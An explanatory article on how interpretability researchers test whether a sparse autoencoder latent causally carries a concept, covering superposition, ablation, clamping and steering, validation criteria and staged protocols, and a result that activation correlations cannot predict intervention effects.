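# Causal tests for deciding whether a sparse dictionary latent carries a concept

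## Sparse dictionaries, concept matches and interventions

In a causal test of a sparse dictionary latent, researchers pick a latent, which is one learned component of a neural network's internal state, that seems to track a concept such as "French text" or "deception". They change the latent while the model runs and measure whether behaviour that depends on the concept changes too. It is easier to name each latent by looking at when it is active, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the latent, which anyone hoping to detect deception or remove an ability needs to know.

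### Why activations mix concepts

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer updates this vector. The vector at a given layer is the model's activation there. A concept here is a property that people have defined and can use to label inputs or outputs.

A neuron, meaning a single number in a layer's activation, usually doesn't stand for one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small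 networks but left open how far it held in real ones. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, then found a case in a working language model. Three neurons each fire on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, but their sum separates "social security" from other word pairs almost perfectly.

Superposition causes interference between features. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so beyond that number some directions overlap, and a measurement along one picks up part of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and explains that a suitable nonlinear decoder can suppress this interference when features are sparse, meaning that any one input contains only a few of them. For example, most text is not French, so the French direction can overlap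 with others and cause little interference.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in the model. Write h for an activation. The encoder computes a sparse code z:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code z usually has many more entries than h, and on any given token nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

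ĥ = b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry of z is one latent. Its row of E decides when it fires and how strongly, and its column of D, the decoder direction dᵢ, is what it writes. (Many papers call latents "features", which invites confusion with whatever the network itself represents.) The part that the reconstruction misses is the error term:

e = h − ĥ, so that h = b + Dz + e exactly.

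Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activation, which pushes most latents to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input, a rule known as TopK.

The reconstruction error e can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be in e. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activation inside GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

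The training objective has no term for French or for a direction's effects on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues noted that those effects can therefore serve as an independent check.

### One latent through a forward pass

Take a toy model whose activation has two numbers, with a dictionary of three latents. All the figures are invented, and b is zero.

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder offset | Decoder direction |
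|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0, 1.25) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Legal language | (1, −0.75) | −0.5 | (1, 0) |
| Computer code | (0, −1.25) | 0 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The input is "Le chat dort sur le", and the activation at the last token is h = (2.0, 2.4). The French latent computes 0 × 2.0 + 1.25 × 2.4 = 3.0 and fires. The legal latent gets 2.0 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the code latent gets −3.0, so ReLU sets both to zero. This gives z = (3, 0, 0), the reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the error is e = (0.2, 0).

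The French and legal directions overlap, so a plain measurement along the legal direction gives 2.0 on this sentence, 1.8 of which comes from the French direction. The legal latent's encoder row subtracts the French part, leaving 0.2 that happens to lie along the legal direction. This is too weak to make the latent fire, but it remains in the activation passed to later layers, so an inactive latent is poor evidence that the information is missing.

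### Matching latents to concepts

A researcher adds the label "French text" afterwards. One common method, activation agreement, scores how well a latent's firing separates examples people have labelled with the concept from those without it. Another measures the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and that of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from activations. A third uses an automated description, a phrase that a second language model generates from text on which the latent fires.

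All three are in regular use. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets, fitted a one-variable classifier to each latent, and kept the best latent for each dataset. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for French latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They ran the same sentences through the model in ten languages and ranked latents by mean activation on French minus mean activation on the other nine. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scored descriptions by having a language model predict a latent's activations on new text from the description alone, then correlating the predictions with the true activations. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), the concept detector is the latent whose automated label defines the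 concept.

These criteria are correlational because none of them alters the model's computation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a toy dictionary whose directions matched the known true ones with a precision of 1.00, but calls the result "still a correlational claim". Confounders can also produce a match. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match latents in vision models to human annotations and warn that a latent may track an attribute only because it responds to a background cue or to something that tends to appear alongside the attribute.

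### Concept recall

Suppose an auditor writes down 100 concepts and asks, for each one, whether the dictionary has a latent that passes a chosen criterion. The share of concepts that pass is the dictionary's concept recall under that criterion:

concept recall = (listed concepts with at least one passing latent) / 100

If 80 of 100 concepts have a latent whose firing agrees well enough with the labels, but only 35 have one whose removal also changes the relevant behaviour, recall is 0.80 under the first criterion and 0.35 under the stricter one. (These numbers are also invented.) The dictionary is the same in both cases, so readers need to know the criterion to interpret a recall figure.

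Templeton and colleagues counted how many London boroughs had a latent of their own. They gave the model each borough's name, took the five most active latents, generated descriptions of them, and had a person judge whether any description singled out the borough. About 60% of the boroughs had such a latent in the largest dictionary, although the model could list all of them when asked. The model may know a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can specify a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

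Correlational recall is also easy to inflate. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures it with 159 labelled classes on AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite observations into vectors. A class counts as covered if some latent reaches a given AUROC, roughly the chance that the latent ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing, and the paper accepts separation in either direction). At a threshold of 0.60, a trained dictionary covered 140 classes and an untrained one with random directions covered 120. At 0.65, they covered 116 and 88.

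The random dictionary's score makes sense because the raw vectors alone covered 151 classes at the lower threshold. A random direction through them is therefore already somewhat informative, and the count takes the best of 1,024 directions. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an SAE with random weights from their own matching score, which seems the minimum correction needed before attributing recall to training.

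### Changing a latent

Three interventions are common in this literature. Ablation removes a latent's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to a reference mean. Clamping fixes the activation at a chosen value regardless of the input. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activation.

For ablation and clamping, if z′ is the code after the change, the new activation is

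h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, call this an error-preserving edit because it leaves e unchanged. In the toy example, ablating the French latent gives (2.0, 2.4) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 0). Feeding the model the edited reconstruction b + Dz′ instead would give (0, 0). This removes the error as well as the latent, so any change in behaviour could come from either removal.

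Unlike steering, clamping adds an amount that depends on the latent's current value. The French latent is already at 3 on this sentence, so clamping it at 5 adds only 2 units of its direction, whereas steering with a multiple of 5 adds all 5. The two edits are the same on a sentence where the latent is at 0.

The effect of the ablation depends on the later layers. Suppose the readout, the behaviour we measure, is the log-odds that the next word is French rather than English, and that it starts at 2.4 in each of two models. In the first model, the later layers use the second coordinate of h as the log-odds, so ablation lowers them from 2.4 to 0, an even chance. In the second, the later layers compute the log-odds as 2.24 + 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, where the 2.24 comes from the earlier French words by another route. This gives 2.24 + 1.6 − 1.44 = 2.4 before ablation and 2.24 + 0.16 = 2.4 after it.

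The latent fires on the same text in both models, points in the same direction and has the same description, so every correlational criterion gives the same result for both. Yet the second model's output would be the same without the latent. These criteria therefore cannot show whether a model's behaviour depends on a matched latent or the latent merely accompanies the concept.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons specific to French, then held the activation of the neuron they found at zero. This raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and some of the others probably perform much of the same function.

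### Decodable and used information

The distinction is older than sparse dictionaries. In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes to predict grammatical properties from language models' activations, and often took high accuracy as proof that the model had learned grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of that accuracy came from the probe itself. They gave every word a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the first could have learned almost any labelling.

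Even a valid probe shows only that information is available in a model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the model uses that information. The researchers worked with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier for a property, projected its directions out of the activations, and repeated this until no such classifier could beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT's word predictions had changed.

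Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so this result shows only that BERT doesn't use them after the point of removal. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy.

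Work on dictionaries took up the same distinction from 2023. For Bricken and colleagues, a good latent has interpretable triggers and downstream effects consistent with them. Cunningham and colleagues found that ablating a latent that fires on apostrophes mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token, as expected of a latent that helps to write "let's". Templeton and colleagues separated the claim that the concept is present whenever the latent fires from the claim that the latent influences behaviour, and tested the second by clamping the latent.

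Practitioners still tend to conflate the two. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional": practitioners choose latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour, then steer or ablate them on that basis.

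## Defining what a latent must do to count

The claim that a latent causally carries a concept is too vague to test. It may mean that a behaviour weakens when researchers remove the latent, or that the behaviour appears when they activate it. It also leaves open how large the change must be, and whether removing another latent would have the same effect. Researchers can test the claim once they split it into four requirements and set a number for each.

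### Four demands

For a given latent and concept, R is a readout that is higher when the model shows more of the behaviour that depends on the concept. In the French example, R is the log-odds that the next word is French.

Necessity means that removing the latent weakens the behaviour on inputs that have the concept:

N = average of (R before ablation − R after ablation) ≥ n

Sufficiency means that activating the latent produces the behaviour on inputs that lack the concept:

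S = average of (R after activation − R before activation) ≥ s

Selectivity means that other behaviour stays where it was. Let Q be a readout for something unrelated, such as the log-odds of the right answer to a sum. Then, for every such Q on a list:

|average change in Q| ≤ q

Advantage over controls means that the effect exceeds that of the same intervention on comparable latents. If the control effects have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

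(N − μ) / σ ≥ k, and likewise for S

The researcher chooses the thresholds n, s, q and k. Necessity here is weaker than logical necessity, since the behaviour only has to weaken, not disappear.

A latent can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Removing almost any active latent may lower the French log-odds a little, so a latent can meet the necessity requirement without having a larger effect than the controls. A latent that supports the model's predictions in general may have a larger effect than every control and still fail the selectivity requirement.

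A latent can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary if the model has another route to that behaviour. In a variant of the toy model, the later layers set the log-odds to the larger of h₂ and a backup signal, which is 2.4 on French text and 0 on English. Ablating the French latent lowers h₂ from 2.4 to 0, but the backup keeps the log-odds at 2.4, so N = 0. On an English sentence where both signals are 0, clamping the latent at 3 raises h₂ to 2.4, so S = 2.4. If the later layers use the smaller of the two signals instead, the latent is necessary but not sufficient, with N = 2.4 and S = 0.

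The two tests also give different results for some real latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports both tests on 405 latents from dictionaries for two small Pythia models, where each latent's concept is the next token most over-represented when the latent is active. Removing the latent had the expected effect in 183 cases. Activating it where it is normally inactive had the expected effect in 162 of those cases and in 100 others. Some of the 100 may be false passes, because the activation test had no control latents.

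The removal test in that paper combines necessity and selectivity. Write ΔL_C for the rise in prediction loss where the next token is the concept's, and ΔL_other for the rise elsewhere. A latent passes if

(ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error > 1.96, and ΔL_C > 0

The second condition excludes latents whose removal improves prediction everywhere but improves it less for the concept. The 1.96 threshold only tests statistical significance, so a tiny effect would pass given enough text. A separate minimum effect size, like n above, prevents this.

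### Weak, middling and strong criteria

Combining the four demands in different ways gives criteria of different strength. The labels below are not standard terms, and each criterion also requires a correlational match.

| Criterion | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Necessity or sufficiency | Accepts latents whose removal harms the model in general |
| Middling | Necessity or sufficiency, plus selectivity and advantage over controls | Accepts latents that can steer a behaviour the model produces without them |
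| Strong | All four | Rejects latents that have a backup, and concepts spread over several latents |

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) proposes a relatively weak definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The definition doesn't mention the model's other behaviour or its other parts.

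A double dissociation, a term from neuroscience, is among the stricter requirements. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses claims about SAE latents, applies it to steering by requiring that activating the latent not produce a different behaviour and that activating a different latent not produce the target behaviour. These conditions roughly correspond to selectivity and advantage over controls. The page concludes that researchers have shown necessity and sufficiency for some strong latents but have rarely measured side effects.

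The strong criterion suits the claim that a latent is the model's only means of producing a behaviour. Most researchers want to make a weaker claim, and the criterion is too strict for that. It would reject the French latent with a backup, even though that latent is one of two working routes to French output.

### What to fix before the test

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should name the exact quantity they want to know and the interventions that would reveal it. For a single latent, this means making eight choices.

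| Choice | Example | Risk if left open |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | The best French match on separate text | Trying runners-up until one passes |
| Concept | Text mostly in French | Moving borderline texts to whichever side helps |
| Inputs | 500 new French and 500 new English sentences | Dropping sentences where the test fails |
| Intervention | Ablation to zero, keeping the error term | Choosing whichever edit has the largest effect |
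| Token positions | The last token | Reporting only the positions that responded |
| Readout | Log-odds of a French next word | Switching to a more sensitive measure |
| Expected sign | Ablation lowers it | Counting a rise and a fall both as success |
| Threshold | A fall of 0.5, and 2 standard deviations above controls | Setting the cutoff just below the result |

*Null Controls* shows how much these choices can matter. The researchers froze their plan on 1 September 2026, including a promise to withdraw the claim if the confidence interval for the advantage over controls included zero. After the first result, they changed several choices and disclosed each one. They changed the concept from the token on which a latent fires to the next token, and the intervention from erasing the latent's whole decoder direction to subtracting only the latent's own contribution.

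The advantage over controls rose only slightly, from 39 to 45 percentage points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the changes. However, the headline pass rate is 45% if the researchers leave out latents whose concept is too rare in the test text to judge, and 31% if they count those latents as failures.

A plan also needs a check that the test can detect an effect. *Null Controls* does this with directions that should affect the concept's token, computed from the gradient of that token's score. In one of the four dictionaries, removing these directions hurt other predictions more than the concept's in 93% of cases, so a latent that fails the test there may still be causal.

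### One latent, two readouts

The readout needs particular care because changing it can reverse the verdict on a latent. For example, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studied PolarBERT, a model of data from the IceCube neutrino detector in Antarctica. PolarBERT summarises each event, a pattern of light pulses in the ice, as 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head uses these numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers then trained an uncertainty head on the same numbers to predict how far off that estimate would be.

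One latent fires on bright, clean events, which have plenty of light and few of the pulses most prone to noise. It separates them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91. Removing it raised the direction head's error by 0.034°, which is below the researchers' 0.05° floor and close to the 0.024° increase from removing comparable latents. Removing it raised the uncertainty head's predicted error by about 36%, far more than the controls did, and the result was the same in all four dictionaries they trained. The latent is therefore causal for the uncertainty head but not for the direction head.

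Even within one network, latents can pass a causal test that measures logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) but fail one that measures accuracy. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Tom and Mary went to the beach, Tom gave a letter to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some latents fire mainly when one particular name is the right answer. Removing one of them cut the model's preference for that name over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits, from about 3.8. Yet after Munigety removed fifteen such latents together, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences.

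Munigety takes the 98% as a sign that the network has redundant pathways. It may have them, but removing fifteen latents is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, so removing all fifteen probably takes away only one or two that matter for any given sentence.

### Which latents to test

Most researchers search by match first, intervening only on latents that already correlate with the concept. Every latent that passes the causal test has then already passed the correlational one, so

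causal recall ≤ correlational recall

whatever the model is like. The mere existence of a gap between the two figures is therefore no discovery, though its size is informative.

Searching first for latents whose activations match a concept also misses latents that drive the concept without detecting it. For example, a latent might fire on the English words "Translate into French:" and make the model write French. It would score badly as a detector of French text, so the search would exclude it from causal testing. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and proposes a way to find latents that steer effectively.

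The alternative is to intervene on every latent and keep those that move the readout. This can find the translation latent, but it produces many more false passes. If effects follow a normal curve, about 2.3% of ordinary latents will exceed a cutoff of two standard deviations. That is 23 latents in a dictionary of 1,024 and more than 360,000 in one of 16 million. Keeping the chance of any false pass among 1,024 latents near 5% requires a cutoff of about 3.9 standard deviations. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues use twenty control latents, which are too few to show how often chance produces an effect that large.

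The high recall of the untrained satellite dictionary showed that match-first searches have a version of this problem too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries with key parts frozen at random values did about as well as trained ones at detecting concepts with a single latent and on a benchmark of targeted edits. But an effect-first search can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to chance.

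One latent in PolarBERT fires on about 41% of events. Its average activation rises with brightness, but its activation barely separates bright events from dim ones. Removing it raised the direction head's error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Raising it above its natural value also hurt performance, so the direction head doesn't use it as a brightness signal. The latent seems to be needed for the whole representation to work. An effect-first search would rank it near the top, and repeating the test on new data would only confirm the effect, so the search also needs a selectivity test.

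Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also searched for latents by their effect. They trained four more dictionaries to preserve the direction head's output and found 39 latents whose removal changed that output more than controls did. None passed validation for any concept on their list, which included brightness, depth and direction. However, their concept test relied on activations, so it would have missed a latent that drives a concept without detecting it. A language model allows a better test because a readout such as the share of output in French itself identifies the concept.

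### Two staged protocols

Two protocols published in 2026 test these requirements in sequence, both starting with a search for latents that match the concept. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues use three stages, with separate data for choosing latents, confirming them and intervening on them.

In the first stage, association, a latent becomes a candidate if it separates events with and without the concept at an AUROC of at least 0.75. The second stage, selectivity, differs from the demand of the same name defined above. It tests whether the latent still separates these events when they are alike in pulse count, total light and direction. The bright-clean latent passed, with its AUROC falling from 0.91 to 0.79.

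The third stage is causal relevance. Write Δ₊ for the rise in the direction head's error on events with the concept after removal, and Δ₋ for the rise on events without it. The latent is causal for the direction head if

Δ₊ ≥ 0.05°, z(Δ₊) ≥ 2 and z(Δ₊ − Δ₋) ≥ 2

where z is the number of standard deviations above the controls. The three conditions correspond to necessity, advantage over controls and a form of selectivity. The researchers test sufficiency separately, by writing a latent's values from one class of events into another.

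Running the stages in this order can exclude an important latent before anyone tests its causal effect. The latent that keeps PolarBERT's representation working failed the second stage, so under a strict reading of the protocol nobody would have intervened on it. The researchers made an exception and found that the latent mattered far more to the direction head than any latent that passed.

Munigety uses five stages:

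1. Probe design: write down the hypotheses, the measurements and what would count as failure.
2. Feature extraction: find candidate latents.
3. Causal validation: ablate or steer them.
4. Robustness testing: repeat the tests on reworded or unfamiliar inputs.
5. Deployment integration: measure error rates and costs when the latents serve as monitors.

Munigety calls a latent a "candidate" until an intervention shifts behaviour in the predicted direction, and a "finding" after that. Munigety also defined in advance what removing a latent could show. The latent is necessary if removal cleanly damages the prediction, contributes if removal weakens it, and is purely correlated if removal does nothing. The name latents contributed. One successful intervention isn't enough, though. When Munigety reworded the sentences to test robustness, the latents still fired reliably, but the average effect of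 removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42.

The neutrino protocol is stricter about what counts as an effect because it uses numerical thresholds and matched control latents. Munigety compares a latent's effect on its own name with its effect on other names, but not with the effect of removing comparable latents. However, Munigety has a separate stage for rewording, which matters more for a language model than for a detector with a fixed data format.

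A protocol can also include an intervention and still meet none of the four demands. Klotz and colleagues check matched latents in vision models by changing the attribute in the input and seeing whether the latent responds. As TopK dictionaries grew, they matched human labels better, but their scores on this check peaked early and then fell sharply. The check can expose a confounded match, but it doesn't intervene on the latent itself, so it can't show whether later layers use that latent.

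### The dispute over "contain"

People disagree about whether a dictionary contains a concept if, for example, one of its latents isolates French text perfectly but no later layer uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation" into three levels. At the first level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. The second also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. The third requires the system to actually use it. The paper doesn't rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

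Those who count unused latents can cite PolarBERT. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues write that the model contains information about event quality that its direction head hardly uses, and they built an uncertainty head that does use it. If a dictionary contained only the concepts the model used, it would have come to contain this one when the new head was trained, even though neither the dictionary nor the activations had changed. That would be strange, which is a good reason not to require that a model use a concept for its dictionary to contain it.

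On the opposing side, Baker and colleagues argue that a state with no causal effect can't be part of an account of how the system performs its tasks. Carrying information is also a very weak requirement, since a person's heart rate would then represent their excitement. Even an untrained dictionary meets it for many concepts. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for refusals. If a layer's activations predict that a model will refuse a request, they would let researchers say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

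Showing that the model uses a latent doesn't establish what the latent means. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain controls how the frog catches prey, but they still debate what that region represents. *Case Study* similarly argues that steering with a direction can produce deceptive output even if that direction isn't the model's representation of deception.

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for two different claims. "The dictionary isolates French text" is a claim about the dictionary and a set of labels, and a correlational test with good controls can support it. Supporting the claim that "the model uses this latent to choose French words" requires an intervention, because it concerns the model and a particular readout.

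## Why activation patterns do not predict the effect of an intervention

Interventions take more work than correlations, so a correlational score that predicted their effects would save researchers a lot of effort. In an early experiment, however, a latent's activation pattern did not predict the effect of intervening on it. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer language models on artificial grammars and fitted sparse dictionaries to their activations. One grammar generates arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so a model must track how many expressions are still missing. The researchers found a latent that fires when, and only when, one expression is missing. They gave the model unfinished sequences that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions, and clamped the latent at its largest value, at zero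 and at minus its largest value. The model wrote the correct number of expressions every time.

Menon and colleagues studied tiny models, with 128 numbers per token. In a grammar for simple English sentences, clamping a latent that fires only on adjectives left the mix of parts of speech in the output essentially unchanged. Other latents may have carried the same information. They then added a term to the dictionary's training objective that mixes the codes of two similar tokens and penalises the dictionary unless the model's output becomes the same mixture of the two outputs. With this term, clamping an adjective latent made nouns more likely, as the grammar requires after an adjective, though the sentences soon became ungrammatical. The method found no such latents for the arithmetic or matched-bracket grammars.

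That experiment found latents for which correlation was a poor guide. Guo and colleagues asked whether any correlational score could do better.

### Intervention attribution

Write F(h) for the readout as a function of the activation h, and Δ(h) for the edit. Ablating latent i makes the edit −zᵢdᵢ, and steering adds a fixed multiple of dᵢ. The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast the readout changes as each number in h increases. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

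α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the readout as a straight line starting from the current activation.

In the earlier toy example, ablating the French latent changes h by (−1.8, −2.4). The first model's log-odds are the second coordinate of h, so the gradient is (0, 1) and the attribution is −2.4. The second model's gradient is (0.8, −0.6), so its attribution is −1.44 + 1.44 = 0. Both attributions match the true effects because both readouts are linear. Attribution therefore distinguishes two models that no correlational criterion could.

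For comparison, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe that predicts the readout from the latent's score, dᵢ · h, across natural prompts. (Here the probe's target is the model's output, not a human label.) If β is its slope, the probe-implied change is

ρ = β × average change in the score

A correlation ranks latents but doesn't predict how far the output will move. However, rescaling either a correlation or a difference between class averages gives the slope β. If ρ is a poor prediction, rescaling these scores can't give a better one.

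### Directions that natural inputs never vary

Suppose an activation h has two numbers that are equal on every natural prompt, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), and the readout is the second number, F(h) = h₂. Raising only the first number by 1 doesn't change the readout. The attribution, which is the dot product of the direction of that change and the gradient of F, is also zero, since (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0. A probe on the first number would instead predict that the readout rises by 1, because on natural prompts the first number predicts the readout perfectly, with a slope of 1.

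More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help. For any number t, the function

F_t(h) = h₂ + t(h₁ − h₂)

gives the same readouts on natural prompts, where h₁ − h₂ is always zero. But raising h₁ by 1 changes F_t by t, which could be any number, positive or negative.

Guo and colleagues prove the general version. Let V be the set of directions that one can build by scaling and adding differences between observed activations, and let ū be the average edit. If ū has any part outside V, there is a direction ζ that is perpendicular to V but not to ū. Take any observed activation x and define

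F̃(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − x)

F̃ and F give the same readout on every natural prompt, but the average effect of the edit differs between them by ū · ζ. Scaling ζ can make this difference any number. So unless researchers know more about F, no statistic computed from activations and outputs can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign. This applies to correlations, rank tests, class averages and probe weights, and to automated descriptions, which depend only on the text where a latent fires.

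Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most eleven. Eleven activations differ in at most ten directions, and for the typical latent more than 99.9% of the steering edit's length lay outside those directions. Larger groups would cover more directions, but a model such as Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activation values per token. If ten tokens vary, covering every direction takes at least 35,841 prompts with the same answer and length. Even that many readouts wouldn't determine the slope of a curved function at each point.

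F̃ may be nothing like a function that a trained network would compute. A good enough theory of what networks compute might rule out most of the alternatives to F, but Guo and colleagues show that limiting how quickly the slope can change isn't enough. Researchers who have the model's weights don't need such a theory, because they can compute the gradient of F directly.

### Three sources of error

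The gap between the two predictions is the sum of three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The table adds the effect of the full edit, which follows from the readout. Where the table lists two activations, they are equally common.

| Term | Natural activations | Readout | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Full effect |
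|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | h³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal numbers | h₂ | Add 1 to h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | h²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual arises because the response is curved. The line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the readout's slope at each point is 3. The probe measures the trend between prompts, while an intervention starts from one prompt and moves away from it.

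The omitted-variable term arises when an edit changes the latent but not the other parts of the activation that rise and fall with it. This is likely in a sparse dictionary, where several latents often follow the same concept. The term also arises across token positions. For example, a probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from ablating a latent that fires earlier in the sentence.

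The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because ablation makes a large edit where the latent is strongly active and none where it is inactive. In the third example, the readout is also most sensitive where the latent is strongly active, with a slope of 1 at h = 2 and 0 at h = 0. The product of edit and slope therefore averages −1, whereas the product of their averages is only −0.5. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so its edit-gradient covariance is zero.

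In the third example, setting h to zero changes the readout by −0.5 on average, exactly as the probe predicts, while the attribution is twice as large. Ablation moves the activation from 2 to 0, a value that natural inputs also produce, so the effect can be estimated from natural data. Correlation can therefore predict the effect of an intervention more accurately than a gradient does. Experiments are needed to determine which is more accurate on real latents.

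### The test on four models

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one public dictionary at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals and languages, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The researchers chose latents with FDFI, a method that scores how important each latent is for predicting the model's output while allowing for dependence between latents. They used 7,063 prompts to choose the latents and 1,755 others to measure effects.

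The attribution for steering along these latents' directions was a median of 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Sampling noise doesn't explain ratios this low, because in simulations where the two were equal, noise produced medians between 7% and 23%.

The researchers then steered with very small steps along 380 directions with large probe coefficients. A typical step changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured response in all 380 cases. This mostly confirms that they computed the gradient correctly, because the gradient is by definition the response to a very small step.

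Ablation is a harder test because it removes the latent's whole contribution. The researchers ablated latents one at a time and compared the result on each prompt with the two predictions.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with true effect, gradient | Correlation with true effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
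| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's figures look worse than chance because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all positions. This made zero predictions rare and improved the results, but the probes still disagreed with the attribution's sign in 16% of cases on Llama and about half on the Gemma models. On the Gemma models, the gradient nearly always gives the right direction for the effect but is only a moderate guide to its size.

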